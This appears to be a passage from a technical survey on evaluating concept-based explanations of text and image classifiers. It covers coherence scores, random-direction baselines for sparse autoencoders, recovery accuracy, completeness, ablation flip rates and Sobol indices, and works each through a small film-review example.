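ConceptSim has an advantage over the intruder test because it uses every activating sentence, not just the top few. But its average may not reveal that a concept has two meanings. For example, suppose ten complaints about pace and ten lines about the director activate the same concept. If the similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between them, ConceptSim is about 0.43. A concept with 20 loosely related sentences would get the same score if every pair had a similarity of 0.43.

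The score also depends on the dataset, since two film reviews are more alike than a film review and a football report. Comparing the score with the average similarity of random sentences from the same data helps account for this. Sentence-BERT may also give low similarity scores to sentences that the classifier treats alike. If a classifier responds to exclamation marks, the sentences that contain them could be about anything, so this real concept would get a poor score.

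Le Bail and colleagues use a second measure, SentenceSim, to compare each sentence with others that share none, one, two or more of its most active concepts. If the concepts have stable meanings, sentences that share more of them should be more similar. Their benchmark includes ConceptSim and SentenceSim, along with measures of the concepts' influence on the output.

### Overlap with human annotation

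Researchers can also compare concepts with passages that people have marked. The beer-review dataset includes 994 reviews in which annotators marked the sentences about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. Jourdan and colleagues used these reviews to compare COCKATIEL with ConRAT, the built-in method that selects excerpts of a fixed length. Neither classifier was trained on the marked passages or the ratings for these four aspects.

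With ConRAT set to select 20 words per concept, the results were:

| | COCKATIEL | ConRAT |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance (F1) | 69.4 | 55.3 |
| Aroma (F1) | 37.7 | 33.6 |
| Palate (F1) | 32.4 | 32.3 |
| Taste (F1) | 48.4 | 42.4 |
| Average F1 | 47.0 | 40.9 |
| Average precision | 40.6 | 43.8 |
| Average recall | 58.4 | 39.7 |

COCKATIEL had higher recall, meaning that it found more of the marked words. ConRAT had slightly better precision, meaning that a larger share of the words it selected were marked. Excerpt length has a large effect on these scores. With ten words per concept, ConRAT's average recall fell to 17.6 and its F1 to 23.8, because a ten-word excerpt cannot cover much of a long marked passage.

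The way concepts were matched to aspects also favours COCKATIEL. Jourdan and colleagues reported the best-matching of 20 concepts for each aspect, and used the same annotations to choose the concept and to score it. Antognini and Faltings reduced ConRAT's ten concepts to the five that overlapped least, then matched these to the aspects by hand. A fairer test would choose the concepts using half of the annotated reviews and score them on the other half.

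Even a perfect F1 would show only that some concept coincides with a topic people consider important. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure how much the concept matters to the classifier. A concept for "aroma" gets the same F1 whether or not it affects the predicted rating. And if the classifier relies on something that nobody marked, such as review length, a concept that captures it gets a low F1.

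Readers want to know a review's opinion as well as its topic, so Antognini and Faltings tested whether excerpts conveyed both. They showed people an excerpt selected by one of five methods, with the rest of the review hidden, and asked them to guess which aspect it was about and whether the opinion was positive or negative. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time, since there were five aspects, including the overall impression, and two possible opinions. People did best with ConRAT's excerpts. COCKATIEL was not among the five methods.

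### Are the measures themselves reliable?

We can't reliably compare concepts using a measure whose scores change each time it is run. Li and colleagues used standard checks from psychological testing to find out which measures were stable. They took 100 concepts from single neurons and 100 from a sparse autoencoder, all in the small language model Pythia-70M. They scored each concept twice and correlated the two sets of scores. They also checked how consistent the scores were across ten batches of the data. A common minimum for both checks is 0.9.

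Four measures fell short:

- A language-model score gave different results when the researchers repeated it. In this measure, GPT-4 describes a concept from a few examples, then uses the description to guess the concept's activation on other text.
- Two word-counting measures, UCI and UMass, varied too much between batches. They treat a concept as coherent if its top words often occur in the same texts.
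- One measure of faithfulness, which follows how the model's training loss responds to a tiny push along the concept, also varied too much between batches.

One concept shows why counting how often words appear together works badly as a measure of coherence. The concept responded to compass directions such as "north", "west" and "southern", which any reader would call coherent. A measure based on the similarity of the words' meanings ranked it first out of 200. UCI, which relies on those counts, ranked it 172nd because a text that mentions one direction often mentions no other.

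The case against the language-model score is less clear. Li and colleagues also asked three people to rate the concepts. The language-model score had a correlation of 0.70 with these ratings, and the similarity measure that Li and colleagues recommend had 0.68. (Another type of correlation put them at 0.67 and 0.70.) The language-model score agreed with people about as well as the similarity measure, but failed because it was not repeatable. Averaging several runs might fix that, but a single run already cost around $1 per concept. The result also comes from only one pipeline and a 2024 GPT-4 model, so an analyst with a newer model should repeat the check rather than assume the score will fail.

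In this small language model, measures of how readable a concept is correlated only weakly (0.0 to 0.3) with measures of how much it affects the model's output. A concept's readability therefore gave almost no information about whether the model used it.

In the film-review example, the excerpts for "cast and crew" are coherent and the label fits them. But the concept's direction is (0, 1, 2), and the head uses only the first position, which is zero, so the concept has no effect on any decision.

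### The interpretability illusion in BERT

A direction may have no single meaning even if its top excerpts are coherent. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. In their example, described earlier, the sentences that gave one number in BERT's last layer its highest values suggested a different label in each dataset.

To find out how common it was, they collected lists of ten top sentences for 25 randomly chosen numbers and 33 random directions, and added 29 lists of sentences drawn at random. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each list, knowing which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both found patterns about as often for random directions as for BERT's own numbers, and far less often in random lists.

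The patterns for random directions were also no weaker than those for BERT's own numbers. When a list had a pattern, it covered an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions, 6.8 for BERT's numbers and 5.1 for random lists. The annotators disagreed about 18% of the lists for random directions and 8% of those for BERT's numbers. This slightly favours BERT's numbers, but with so few lists the difference could easily be chance.

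Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. One, as explained earlier, is that each dataset occupies its own region of activation space.

Another is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction often resemble each other, whether or not the direction means anything. The same happens in the invented classifier. For the arbitrary direction (3, −2, 1), the top excerpts are the three complaints, with scores of 12 for e2 and 8 each for e1 and e5. The direction has no special connection to dullness, but the complaints lie close together, so many directions rank them highest.

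The researchers tested this proposed cause by comparing the similarities among the top sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours in the full space. The two sets of similarities overlapped more for directions in which annotators had found a pattern (0.026) than for those in which they had not (0.010), and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both values are small on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, so the test supports the proposed cause but does not show that it accounts for most of the patterns.

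The last cause is that people are good at finding patterns. Some annotators reported about 0.5 patterns per list, while another reported 1.6.

Unusual sentences add to the problem. Among the questions from Quora, the 1% furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 of BERT's 768 numbers. Removing these outliers did not remove the illusion, but outliers are easy to look for. If the same excerpt heads the lists of several concepts, it may be there because it is unusual, and the analyst should read further down each list before choosing a label.

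### Comparing trained concepts with random ones

The BERT study used unoptimised directions. Sparse autoencoders learn their directions from data, so they might do much better than chance. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B by training autoencoders with some parts kept at or near their random starting values.

In the earlier notation, an autoencoder has a table *E* that determines which texts activate each feature, and a table *D* that holds the concept directions. The researchers made three restricted versions:

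- In the first, *D* stayed random and only the rest of the autoencoder learned.
- In the second, *D* could change, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the third, *E* stayed random, so training could change only the threshold at which a feature activates and the directions in *D*.

The second version did almost as well as the fully trained autoencoder. When GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions and tested them on the 100 texts described above, its average accuracy was 88% for the second version and 90% for the fully trained one. The second version's descriptions included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which gives no sign that the direction it describes was held near a random one.

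Tests that go beyond reading excerpts did not clearly separate the two either. In one, the researchers looked for the single feature that best detects a property such as sentiment or news topic. An autoencoder with completely random directions reached 70% accuracy, the same as a fully trained one, while guessing would give 50%. With 73,728 features to choose from in Gemma-2-2B, almost any property will match some feature by luck. Picking the best beer-review concept out of 20 has the same problem on a much smaller scale.

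Another test replaced features of "Paris" with those of "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there. The autoencoder with directions held near random scored 0.73, and the fully trained one scored 0.72. Because the combination of features to swap is learned, a good score does not show that each feature is meaningful by itself.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the language model itself. A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but similar inputs can still produce similar activations in it, and an autoencoder can sort those into readable groups. The groups' coherence then comes from the texts rather than from anything the network has learned.

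The same results support a reasonable defence of sparse autoencoders. Holding a direction at a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of its squared length free to change, and *E* could learn without restriction in that version. Since *E* determines which texts activate a feature, it also largely determines whether the feature is easy to describe. When *E* stayed random, only about 30% of the features reached a description accuracy above 70%. Reconstruction was also much worse with completely random directions or a random *E*, which accounted for 58% to 60% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for the same type of autoencoder after full training. So training does contribute something, although a description score of 90% is poor evidence of what it contributes.

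Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The top-*k* type, on which ClassifSAE is based, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all the features were equally common. The method can therefore find true features under favourable conditions, but rare concepts are the most likely to be missing or wrong.

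Li and colleagues provide some independent support. In Pythia-70M, sparse autoencoder concepts did better than single neurons on all the measures they compared, including measures of influence on the output. The autoencoder concepts did worse than a concept the researchers had defined in advance with examples. But single neurons are a weaker baseline than a random version of the autoencoder, so this result does not resolve the doubts raised by the random baselines.

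Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. They suggest that a new autoencoder that clearly outperformed the random versions would be better evidence of real features. All of this work concerns language models that generate text. A classifier's activations may be organised more tightly around its classes, which could make random directions look better or worse.

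To check whether readable excerpt lists are evidence for a particular classifier's concepts, an analyst can draw 20 random directions in the same activation space, collect their top excerpts from the same pool, and mix these lists with those of the real concepts. The same person or language model then labels and tests all the lists without knowing which are which. If the random directions do about as well as the real concepts, the readable lists are not evidence for those concepts.

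## Testing whether the concepts together reproduce the decisions

The most direct way to test whether a set of concepts contains the information behind a classifier's decisions is to discard everything in the activation except the concepts, run the head on what remains, and count how many decisions stay the same. This test is needed because concepts can have readable excerpts and accurate labels but still lack some of that information.

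### Recovery accuracy

The analyst runs a text through the encoder to get its activation *a*, rebuilds an approximate activation *â* from the concept scores and directions, and passes *â* to the unchanged head *g*. Recovery accuracy is the share of texts for which the head picks the same class as before:

recovery accuracy = (number of texts where *g*(*â*) and *g*(*a*) give the same class) / (number of texts).

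In the film-review example, NMF found the directions (2, 1, 0) for "dull" and (0, 1, 2) for "cast and crew". To test one concept alone, set the other's scores to zero. With only "dull", e5 becomes 2 × (2, 1, 0) = (4, 2, 0). Its first number is still above 3, so the head still predicts "negative". With only "cast and crew", e5 becomes (0, 1, 2) and the prediction changes. The results for all six excerpts are:

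| Concepts kept | Total squared error | Decisions reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| "Dull" only | 90 | 6 of 6 |
| "Cast and crew" only | 90 | 3 of 6 |
| Neither | 188 | 3 of 6 |

"Cast and crew" adds nothing to the pair's perfect score. Alone, it does no better than an activation of zeros, which matches three of the six decisions because the head always predicts "not negative" for it. An analyst who tested only the pair would see just the perfect score and might report both concepts as reasons for the decisions.

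On real text classifiers, most methods score highly. Le Bail and colleagues extracted 20 concepts with each of five methods and averaged each method's recovery accuracy over four datasets. The averages ranged from 96.5% to 99.5% for BERT, and from 88.9% to 98.3% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. ICA had the highest average for BERT, although removing any one of its concepts rarely changed a decision.

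Scores this close to 100% make it hard to choose between methods. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) found the same with a retinal image classifier. Four methods kept 99% to 100% accuracy on rebuilt activations, but their scores on a test that deletes the most important concepts ranged from 0.455 to 0.954. Recovery accuracy is therefore better for rejecting a set of concepts than for ranking the sets that pass.

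### Why reconstruction error misleads

"Dull" and "cast and crew" each leave a squared error of 90, but one reproduces every decision and the other only half. Reconstruction error counts every part of the activation, including parts that the head does not use, so Le Bail and colleagues prefer recovery accuracy.

A small reconstruction error can also change the decision. Suppose a reconstruction of e5 is exact except that its first number is 2.9 instead of 4. The squared error is only 1.21, but the decision changes. Bhusal and colleagues argue more generally that, with a linear head, the change in the class scores is the reconstruction error multiplied by the head's weights, so large weights can turn a tiny error into a large change in the probabilities.

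They also compared three NMF-based methods on an image network trained on ImageNet. The methods' order by reconstruction error was the exact reverse of their order by how far the predictions moved:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 |

FACE's training penalises this divergence, so its result is expected. ICE and CRAFT have no such penalty, yet they still rank in opposite orders.

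Recovery accuracy also has a weakness, because it measures only whether the winning class stays the same. For photos of English springer spaniels, ICE and CRAFT kept the correct class but shifted the probabilities considerably. Likewise, if a spam filter's probability for an email falls from 0.99 to 0.51 after reconstruction, the decision is the same, but the concepts have missed most of what made the filter confident. The average change in probability is therefore worth reporting too.

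### The completeness score

Yeh and colleagues define a related measure that corrects for guessing:

completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the original classifier − chance).

A completeness score of 1 means the concepts preserve the classifier's full accuracy, and 0 means they do no better than guessing. On IMDB film reviews, four concepts built from ten-word stretches of text had a completeness score of 0.97 for a small network with 90% accuracy. If guessing is right half the time, predictions from the concepts are about 89% accurate.

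"Accuracy" here means agreement with the true labels, so it can miss disagreement with the classifier. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and the head also labels 900 correctly when it runs on rebuilt activations. If they make no errors on the same reviews, completeness is 1 even though their predictions differ on 200 reviews. Measuring agreement with the classifier's own predictions is better.

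The definition also allows any mapping from concept scores back to an activation and takes the best one. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a network with 500 hidden units for this. Such a network can use correlations that the classifier ignores. In the film-review example, the "cast and crew" scores for e1 to e6 are 0, 0, 2, 3, 1 and 2, and the three negative excerpts happen to have the lowest scores. A mapping could therefore set the first number of the activation to

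6 − 2 × ("cast and crew" score),

which gives 6, 6, 2, 0, 4 and 2. The head then makes all six decisions correctly. "Cast and crew" gets a completeness of 1, even though the head makes no use of it.

This also distorts the credit each concept receives. Yeh and colleagues divide the completeness score among the concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory. A concept's share is the average amount it adds to completeness over every order of adding the concepts. With NMF's own reconstruction, "dull" gets 1 and "cast and crew" gets 0. With the learned mapping, either concept is enough by itself, so each gets 0.5.

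### How the explanation combines its concepts

Kumar and Ahuja argue that every measure of this kind depends on its surrogate, the simplified model that combines the concepts into a prediction. They say the surrogate stands for the reasoning a person would have to do to get from the explanation to the decision. If it contains a trained network, the explanation may look simple only because the network does the difficult part of that reasoning. They want a surrogate that is as simple as possible and uses everything in the explanation, including the importance assigned to each concept. They also want to measure errors across all classes, not just the predicted one.

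Their own measure, SURF, multiplies each concept score by the concept's stated importance for a class and adds the results:

estimated score for a class = Σ (importance of concept *k* for the class) × (score of concept *k*).

It then compares these estimates with the classifier's real class scores, and the estimated probabilities with the real ones. The distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences, so it runs from 0 to 1.

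In the film-review example, the score for "negative" is exactly 2 × "dull" + 0 × "cast and crew" − 3. If an analyst gives both concepts an importance of 2, the sum is above zero for all six excerpts, so it labels all six "negative" and gets three wrong. Recovery accuracy would still be 6 of 6, because it does not use the importances.

There is no known correct faithfulness score to compare a measure with, so Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose order they knew in advance. The perfect explanation used the weights of the network's own last layer. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concept directions as well. A good measure should get steadily worse. The network classified images of objects, and the table shows how often each surrogate picked the same class as the network:

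| Explanation | Learned network (completeness) | Rebuild and run the head | SURF | SURF: distance between probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Everything random | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

The learned network did far better with random concepts than with perfect ones. This result depended on how the researchers trained the network, since a version trained to match the class scores got about 6% in all three rows. A measure that depends so heavily on the training of an extra network is hard to trust. Rebuilding the activation and running the head detected the random directions but not the random importances. That failure matters only if the explanation reports importances.

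Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods, each with five concepts per class:

| Method | How it finds concepts | Distance between probabilities | Same class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | as MCD, with an image segmentation model | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | subspaces instead of single directions | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | NMF | 0.628 | 98.9% |
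| CRAFT | repeated NMF | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | training for completeness | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | SVD | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. One reason they give is that most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, and those concepts describe other images poorly. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can also match the original class scores only by adding a leftover part of the activation that the explanation does not show.

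The conclusion is fair for a reader who wants to work out the prediction from the concepts and their importances, but it is too harsh on the concepts themselves. CRAFT's importances come from a sensitivity analysis and were not designed to be weights in a sum. If the weights make every class score ten times too small, the classes keep their order but their probabilities become nearly equal. A difference in scale like this could partly explain why CRAFT has 90.6% agreement but a distance of 0.878.

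The distinction between the concepts and the way of combining them also applies to text. SURF requires a linear last step, so it suits splitting the network just before the final layer, not at the earlier point ClassifSAE uses for generative language models. The rankings of the methods are less likely to carry over to text, because only one of the three tasks used a transformer and only two methods could run on it. On that task, estimating people's ages from photos, the sparse autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

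### Accurate predictions from wrongly named concepts

A set of concepts can reproduce the decisions even when the concepts' names are wrong. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that keep a trained encoder, turn its activations into scores for named concepts, and train a new head on those scores. Researchers usually judge such models by their accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photos in 100 classes, scores from random directions gave about the same accuracy as scores from the same number of named concepts. Accuracy rose as the number of random directions grew.

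If the activations vary in only *m* independent ways, the scores along *m* random directions are normally enough to determine each activation exactly, just as *m* equations determine *m* unknowns. A new head can recover the activation from these scores and then apply the old head's calculation. In the film-review example, the activations vary in two ways, so two arbitrary directions such as (1, −1, 1) and (1, 3, −1) are enough. For e5, the scores are 3 and 11, and half their difference is 4, the first number in the activation. The same calculation gives the first number for the other five excerpts. A new head could therefore make every decision correctly from these two scores, even if the analyst had named the directions "great acting" and "clever script".

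Schmalwasser and colleagues directly tested whether the concept scores match their names, using artificial images of coloured, textured shapes with known concepts. They compared the trained head with a fixed head that applied the correct rule from concepts to classes. The fixed head works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy with trained head | Accuracy with correct rule |
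|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on images from the task | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| Correct labels on very different images | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP, a model that matches images with text | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 100% | 4% |

Random labelling errors did little harm because they averaged out in training, but systematic errors did not average out. If a labelling model marks "boat" wherever it detects water, the learned concept responds to water. The same could happen with text if a language model labelled every sentence containing "slow" as a complaint about pace.

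The algebra applies to any list of numbers, so it transfers to text. The percentages don't transfer because they come from very simple images, but the earlier results for CB-LLM suggest that the problem occurs with text too.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test on images that does not need a correct rule from concepts to classes, which rarely exists for film reviews. The test replaces the model's concept predictions with the true values and measures accuracy again. If the head uses the concepts as named, accuracy should stay the same or rise. Accuracy fell sharply for the label-free concept bottleneck model, the type that Schmalwasser and colleagues trained with CLIP's labels.

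Concepts found without labels have a related problem. Recovery accuracy depends on what the directions can represent together, so it cannot show which set of concepts is right. In the film-review example, SVD's two directions score 6 of 6, as do NMF's. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues described earlier, one type of sparse autoencoder accounted for about 67% of the variation but closely matched only three of the 3,200 features, even when all the features were equally common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar point about sentences that describe a language model's activations. A sentence can be wrong about what an activation does and still identify it well enough for the activation to be rebuilt.

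### Controls for a reconstruction test

A recovery accuracy of 95% means little without a comparison. The most useful comparison is with the same number of random directions, using the same procedure to rebuild the activations. In the film-review example, the two arbitrary directions above reproduce 5 of the 6 decisions (all but e6), even with the original head, when the activations are rebuilt as closely as those directions allow. Two directions cover most of a three-number activation, so NMF's 6 of 6 is much less impressive than it looks. For an activation with 768 numbers, 20 random directions should do far worse, although a learned mapping reduces the difference.

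When an explanation highlights a few concepts from a larger set, another useful baseline is to choose the same number at random from that set. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that an ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 79.2% with only its top three concepts, and to 54.9% with three random ones. The top concepts were clearly better, but the random ones still kept more than half of the original accuracy.

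The test should use texts that were not used to find the concepts. Otherwise, an analyst with as many concepts as excerpts could give each excerpt its own concept and reproduce every decision in the pool without learning anything general. *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja, 2025) therefore finds the concepts on one part of the data and measures faithfulness on another. For text, excerpts from the same document should stay on the same side of the split.

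If the concepts come from a different collection than the texts the classifier now handles, the analyst can train a second, simple classifier to tell the two collections' activations apart, which requires no concept labels. In experiments by Schmalwasser and colleagues, the more easily the collections could be told apart, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9.

When one class is common, the analyst needs to report results for each class separately. If a filter marks 5% of emails as spam, a reconstruction that always leads to a "not spam" prediction has a recovery accuracy of 95% but reproduces none of the spam decisions. COCKATIEL's pool contains only texts that the classifier assigns to one class, so a reconstruction that always led to that class would score 100% on it. The test therefore also needs texts that the classifier assigns to other classes. The analyst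 should group texts by the classifier's prediction, because grouping them by true label would again mix in the classifier's mistakes.

An evaluation should report agreement separately for texts near the decision boundary, because a confident decision can stay the same even when the reconstruction error is large. Suppose reconstruction changes 20 decisions out of 1,000, all among the 100 texts whose two highest class scores are closest. Reconstruction preserves 98% of decisions overall but only 80% for those 100 texts, which are often the ones people dispute.

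## Testing whether the classifier uses each concept

A set of concepts can reproduce every decision even if some of them have no effect on those decisions, like "cast and crew" in the film-review example. To find out what one concept contributes, an analyst changes it inside the activation, keeps the others fixed and observes the head's output. Because this is an experiment on the classifier, it can distinguish concepts that affect decisions from concepts that merely occur in the same texts.

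### Removing a concept from the activation

The simplest ablation sets a concept's score to zero, rebuilds the activation from the remaining scores and runs the head again. For e5, "a tedious script despite its famous cast", removing the concept "dull" lowers the score for "negative" from 1 to −3, so the prediction changes.

When the reconstruction is imperfect, the test should compare two rebuilt activations, one with the concept and one without it. Otherwise the reconstruction error would count as part of the concept's effect.

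Li and colleagues describe an alternative that needs only a direction and no reconstruction. It finds the activation closest to the original one for which the product with the direction is zero. If *a* is the activation and *v* the direction, the answer is

*a*′ = *a* − ((*v* · *a*) / (*v* · *v*)) *v*.

The fraction is how much of the direction the activation contains, and the formula subtracts that much of it. This is called projecting out the direction. For e5 and "dull", the fraction is 11/5 = 2.2, and the new activation is (−0.4, 0.8, 2). The head again predicts "not negative".

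The two procedures give different results when concept directions overlap. NMF gives e3, "directed by a newcomer from Lyon", a "dull" score of zero, but projecting out "dull" still lowers e3's score for "negative" from −3 to −3.8. Zeroing the NMF score leaves e3 unchanged, which makes more sense for an excerpt without a complaint.

Projection is more useful as a check that does not depend on a method's own reconstruction, and HI-Concept needs such a check.

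### Flip rates

Le Bail and colleagues measure an ablation's effect by the change in accuracy, the share of predictions that flip, and the average distance between the class probabilities before and after. They mainly report flips because the three measures ranked the methods in the same order in their experiments.

The overall flip rate covers all texts, including those without the concept, where removing it changes nothing. The conditional flip rate covers only texts that contain the concept. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reviews complain about the sound, and removing that concept flips the classifier's prediction for 80 of them. The overall flip rate is 0.8%, and the conditional rate is 80%.

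In the film-review example, zeroing each concept gives these results:

| Concept removed | Present in | Predictions that flip | Overall flip rate | Conditional flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dull" | e1, e2, e5, e6 | e1, e2, e5 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| "Cast and crew" | e3, e4, e5, e6 | none | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

The prediction for e6, "a little slow, with a cameo by the director", stays the same because the classifier already called it "not negative".

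Both rates are worth reporting. The conditional rate measures how decisive a concept is in texts that contain it, which matters to someone disputing a single decision. Someone auditing the whole classifier has more use for the overall rate, which is the share of all decisions that depend on the concept.

The conditional rate also depends on the score at which a concept counts as present. If "dull" counts as present only at a score of 2 or more, e6 is excluded and the rate rises from 75% to 100%. Low scores can be misleading in real classifiers too. One feature that Kerrigan and colleagues examined responded most strongly to mentions of the Space Shuttle, but also weakly to the verb "shuttled" in an unrelated story.

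Flip rates, like recovery accuracy, miss any influence that doesn't change the predicted class. Suppose the head also subtracted the "cast and crew" score, making the "negative" score 2 × "dull" − "cast and crew" − 3. Removing "cast and crew" would change the score of all four excerpts that contain it, but only e5's prediction would flip. The average change in probability would also reflect the changes in the other three.

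### Concepts that only accompany a class

The classifier predicts "not negative" for three of the four excerpts that mention cast and crew, compared with three of the six excerpts overall. Ranking concepts by this share would make "cast and crew" look like a sign of a favourable review, although removing the concept has no effect.

For each feature, SAEfarer collects the texts in which at least one token activates the feature, then builds a confusion matrix, a table that counts these texts by predicted and correct class. The user can sort features by the share of their texts that the classifier labels "sports", for example, or by the share of science and technology articles that it mistakes for business. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that these rankings show correlation, not whether a feature has a causal effect.

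Such a ranking is still useful for searching thousands of features, especially for groups of errors. The analyst can then ablate the features that look interesting. This shortlist may leave out a feature that influences many decisions but occurs about equally often in every predicted class.

Le Bail and colleagues analyse an error by a language model trained on AG News, which labelled a report on Lithuania's Olympic basketball win over the United States as "world" instead of "sports". Three ClassifSAE concepts were active. Two were associated with sports, and the third was associated with world news and responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the mark of a news agency. The researchers conclude that the third concept led to the error. One could test this by ablating that concept and checking whether the label changes.

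That explanation is plausible, since the agency's mark often appears in world news. Setting the third concept to zero tests it directly. If the prediction changes to "sports", the error depended on that concept, but if it stays "world", something else in the activation was enough to cause the error.

### Gradients

Ablation needs an extra run of the head for every concept. A gradient is faster because it covers all concepts at once, estimating how quickly the output changes with each concept's score. In the example, the score for "negative" is 2 × "dull" + 0 × "cast and crew" − 3, so the gradient is 2 for "dull" and 0 for "cast and crew" in every excerpt.

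The gradient alone does not reflect how much of the concept a text contains. For "dull", it is 2 even in e3, which contains no complaint. Multiplying the gradient by the concept score gives 6 for e2, 2 for e6 and 0 for e3. Because this head is linear, ablation lowers the score for "negative" by exactly these amounts.

With a non-linear output, the gradient for a concept can differ greatly from the effect of removing that concept. If a classifier gives a review a 99% probability of being negative, a tiny change in a concept score barely changes that probability, so the gradient is close to zero even if removing the whole concept would reverse the decision. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from concept scores of zero to the actual scores.

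Li and colleagues compared several measures of a concept's influence in a small language model, some based on ablation and others on gradients. The measures' rankings of the concepts agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of about 0.5. Ablation tests more directly whether a decision depends on a concept, since a gradient measures only the effect of a very small change.

Multiplying gradients by scores also shows which concept matters most in each text. Fel and colleagues used integrated gradients to count how often each concept was the most important one for an image classifier's "lemon" class. The texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the pictures. When the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the classifier was right only 40% of the time. For a spam filter, the same analysis could show which kinds of phrase dominate its decisions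 and which tend to lead to mistakes.

### Total Sobol indices

COCKATIEL ranks its concepts by total Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each concept when all the scores vary at random. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each concept, called a mask, and multiply the concept's score by it.
2. Rebuild the activation from the masked scores and run the head.
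3. Repeat with many sets of masks and compute the variance of the output.
4. For one concept, compute how much the output varies when only that concept's mask changes, average this over many settings of the other masks, and divide by the variance from step 3.

If *Y* is the output and *M* the set of masks, the total index of concept *i* is

*S*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | all masks in *M* except *i*'s)] / Var(*Y*).

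Jourdan and colleagues estimate this with the Jansen estimator, which compares pairs of runs whose masks differ only for the concept being tested. It divides half the average squared difference between the two outputs by the total variance. They also choose masks that cover the possible combinations more evenly than ordinary random sampling would, so they need fewer runs to get a stable estimate.

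The word "total" means that the index includes interactions. Suppose the output is the product of two masks. Each mask alone accounts for 3/7 of the variance, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 1/7. The total index counts the interaction for both concepts, so each gets 4/7 and the two indices add up to more than 1.

In the film-review example, for any excerpt that contains "dull", the concept "dull" has an index of 1 and "cast and crew" has an index of 0. Because the formula divides by the output's variance, a concept can have a high index even if masking barely changes the output, as long as that concept accounts for nearly all of the small change.

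The index also has no sign. When a head is linear, a concept's index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of the squared contributions. If three concepts contribute 4, 2 and −3 to the score for "negative", their indices are about 0.55, 0.14 and 0.31. The third concept ranks second, although removing it would raise the score. An analyst who reports Sobol indices should therefore also report the direction of each effect and the flip rate.

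### The ClassifSAE benchmark

Le Bail and colleagues made the broadest comparison of ablation effects for text classifiers. They used five methods to extract 20 concepts from each of seven language models on each of four datasets: AG News, IMDB film reviews and two collections of tweets, one labelled for offensive language and one for sentiment. The table gives averages over the datasets for the smallest and largest models. Coherence is the ConceptSim score, adjusted so that an average pair of sentences from the same dataset scores zero.

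| Method | BERT: decisions reproduced | BERT: conditional flip rate | BERT: coherence | Llama 8B: decisions reproduced | Llama 8B: conditional flip rate | Llama 8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5% | 2.5% | 0.01 | 93.6% | 3.7% | 0.04 |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 0.25 | 89.2% | 2.4% | 0.39 |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 | 98.3% | 7.3% | 0.10 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 88.9% | 16.0% | 0.07 |
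| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 | 96.4% | 17.6% | 0.37 |

On BERT, HI-Concept had by far the highest flip rate but low coherence. ClassifSAE had the highest coherence and the second-highest flip rate. HI-Concept also had the highest flip rate on five of the other six models. On the sixth, Llama 8B, ClassifSAE had the highest flip rate, and HI-Concept ranked below even the ordinary sparse autoencoder.

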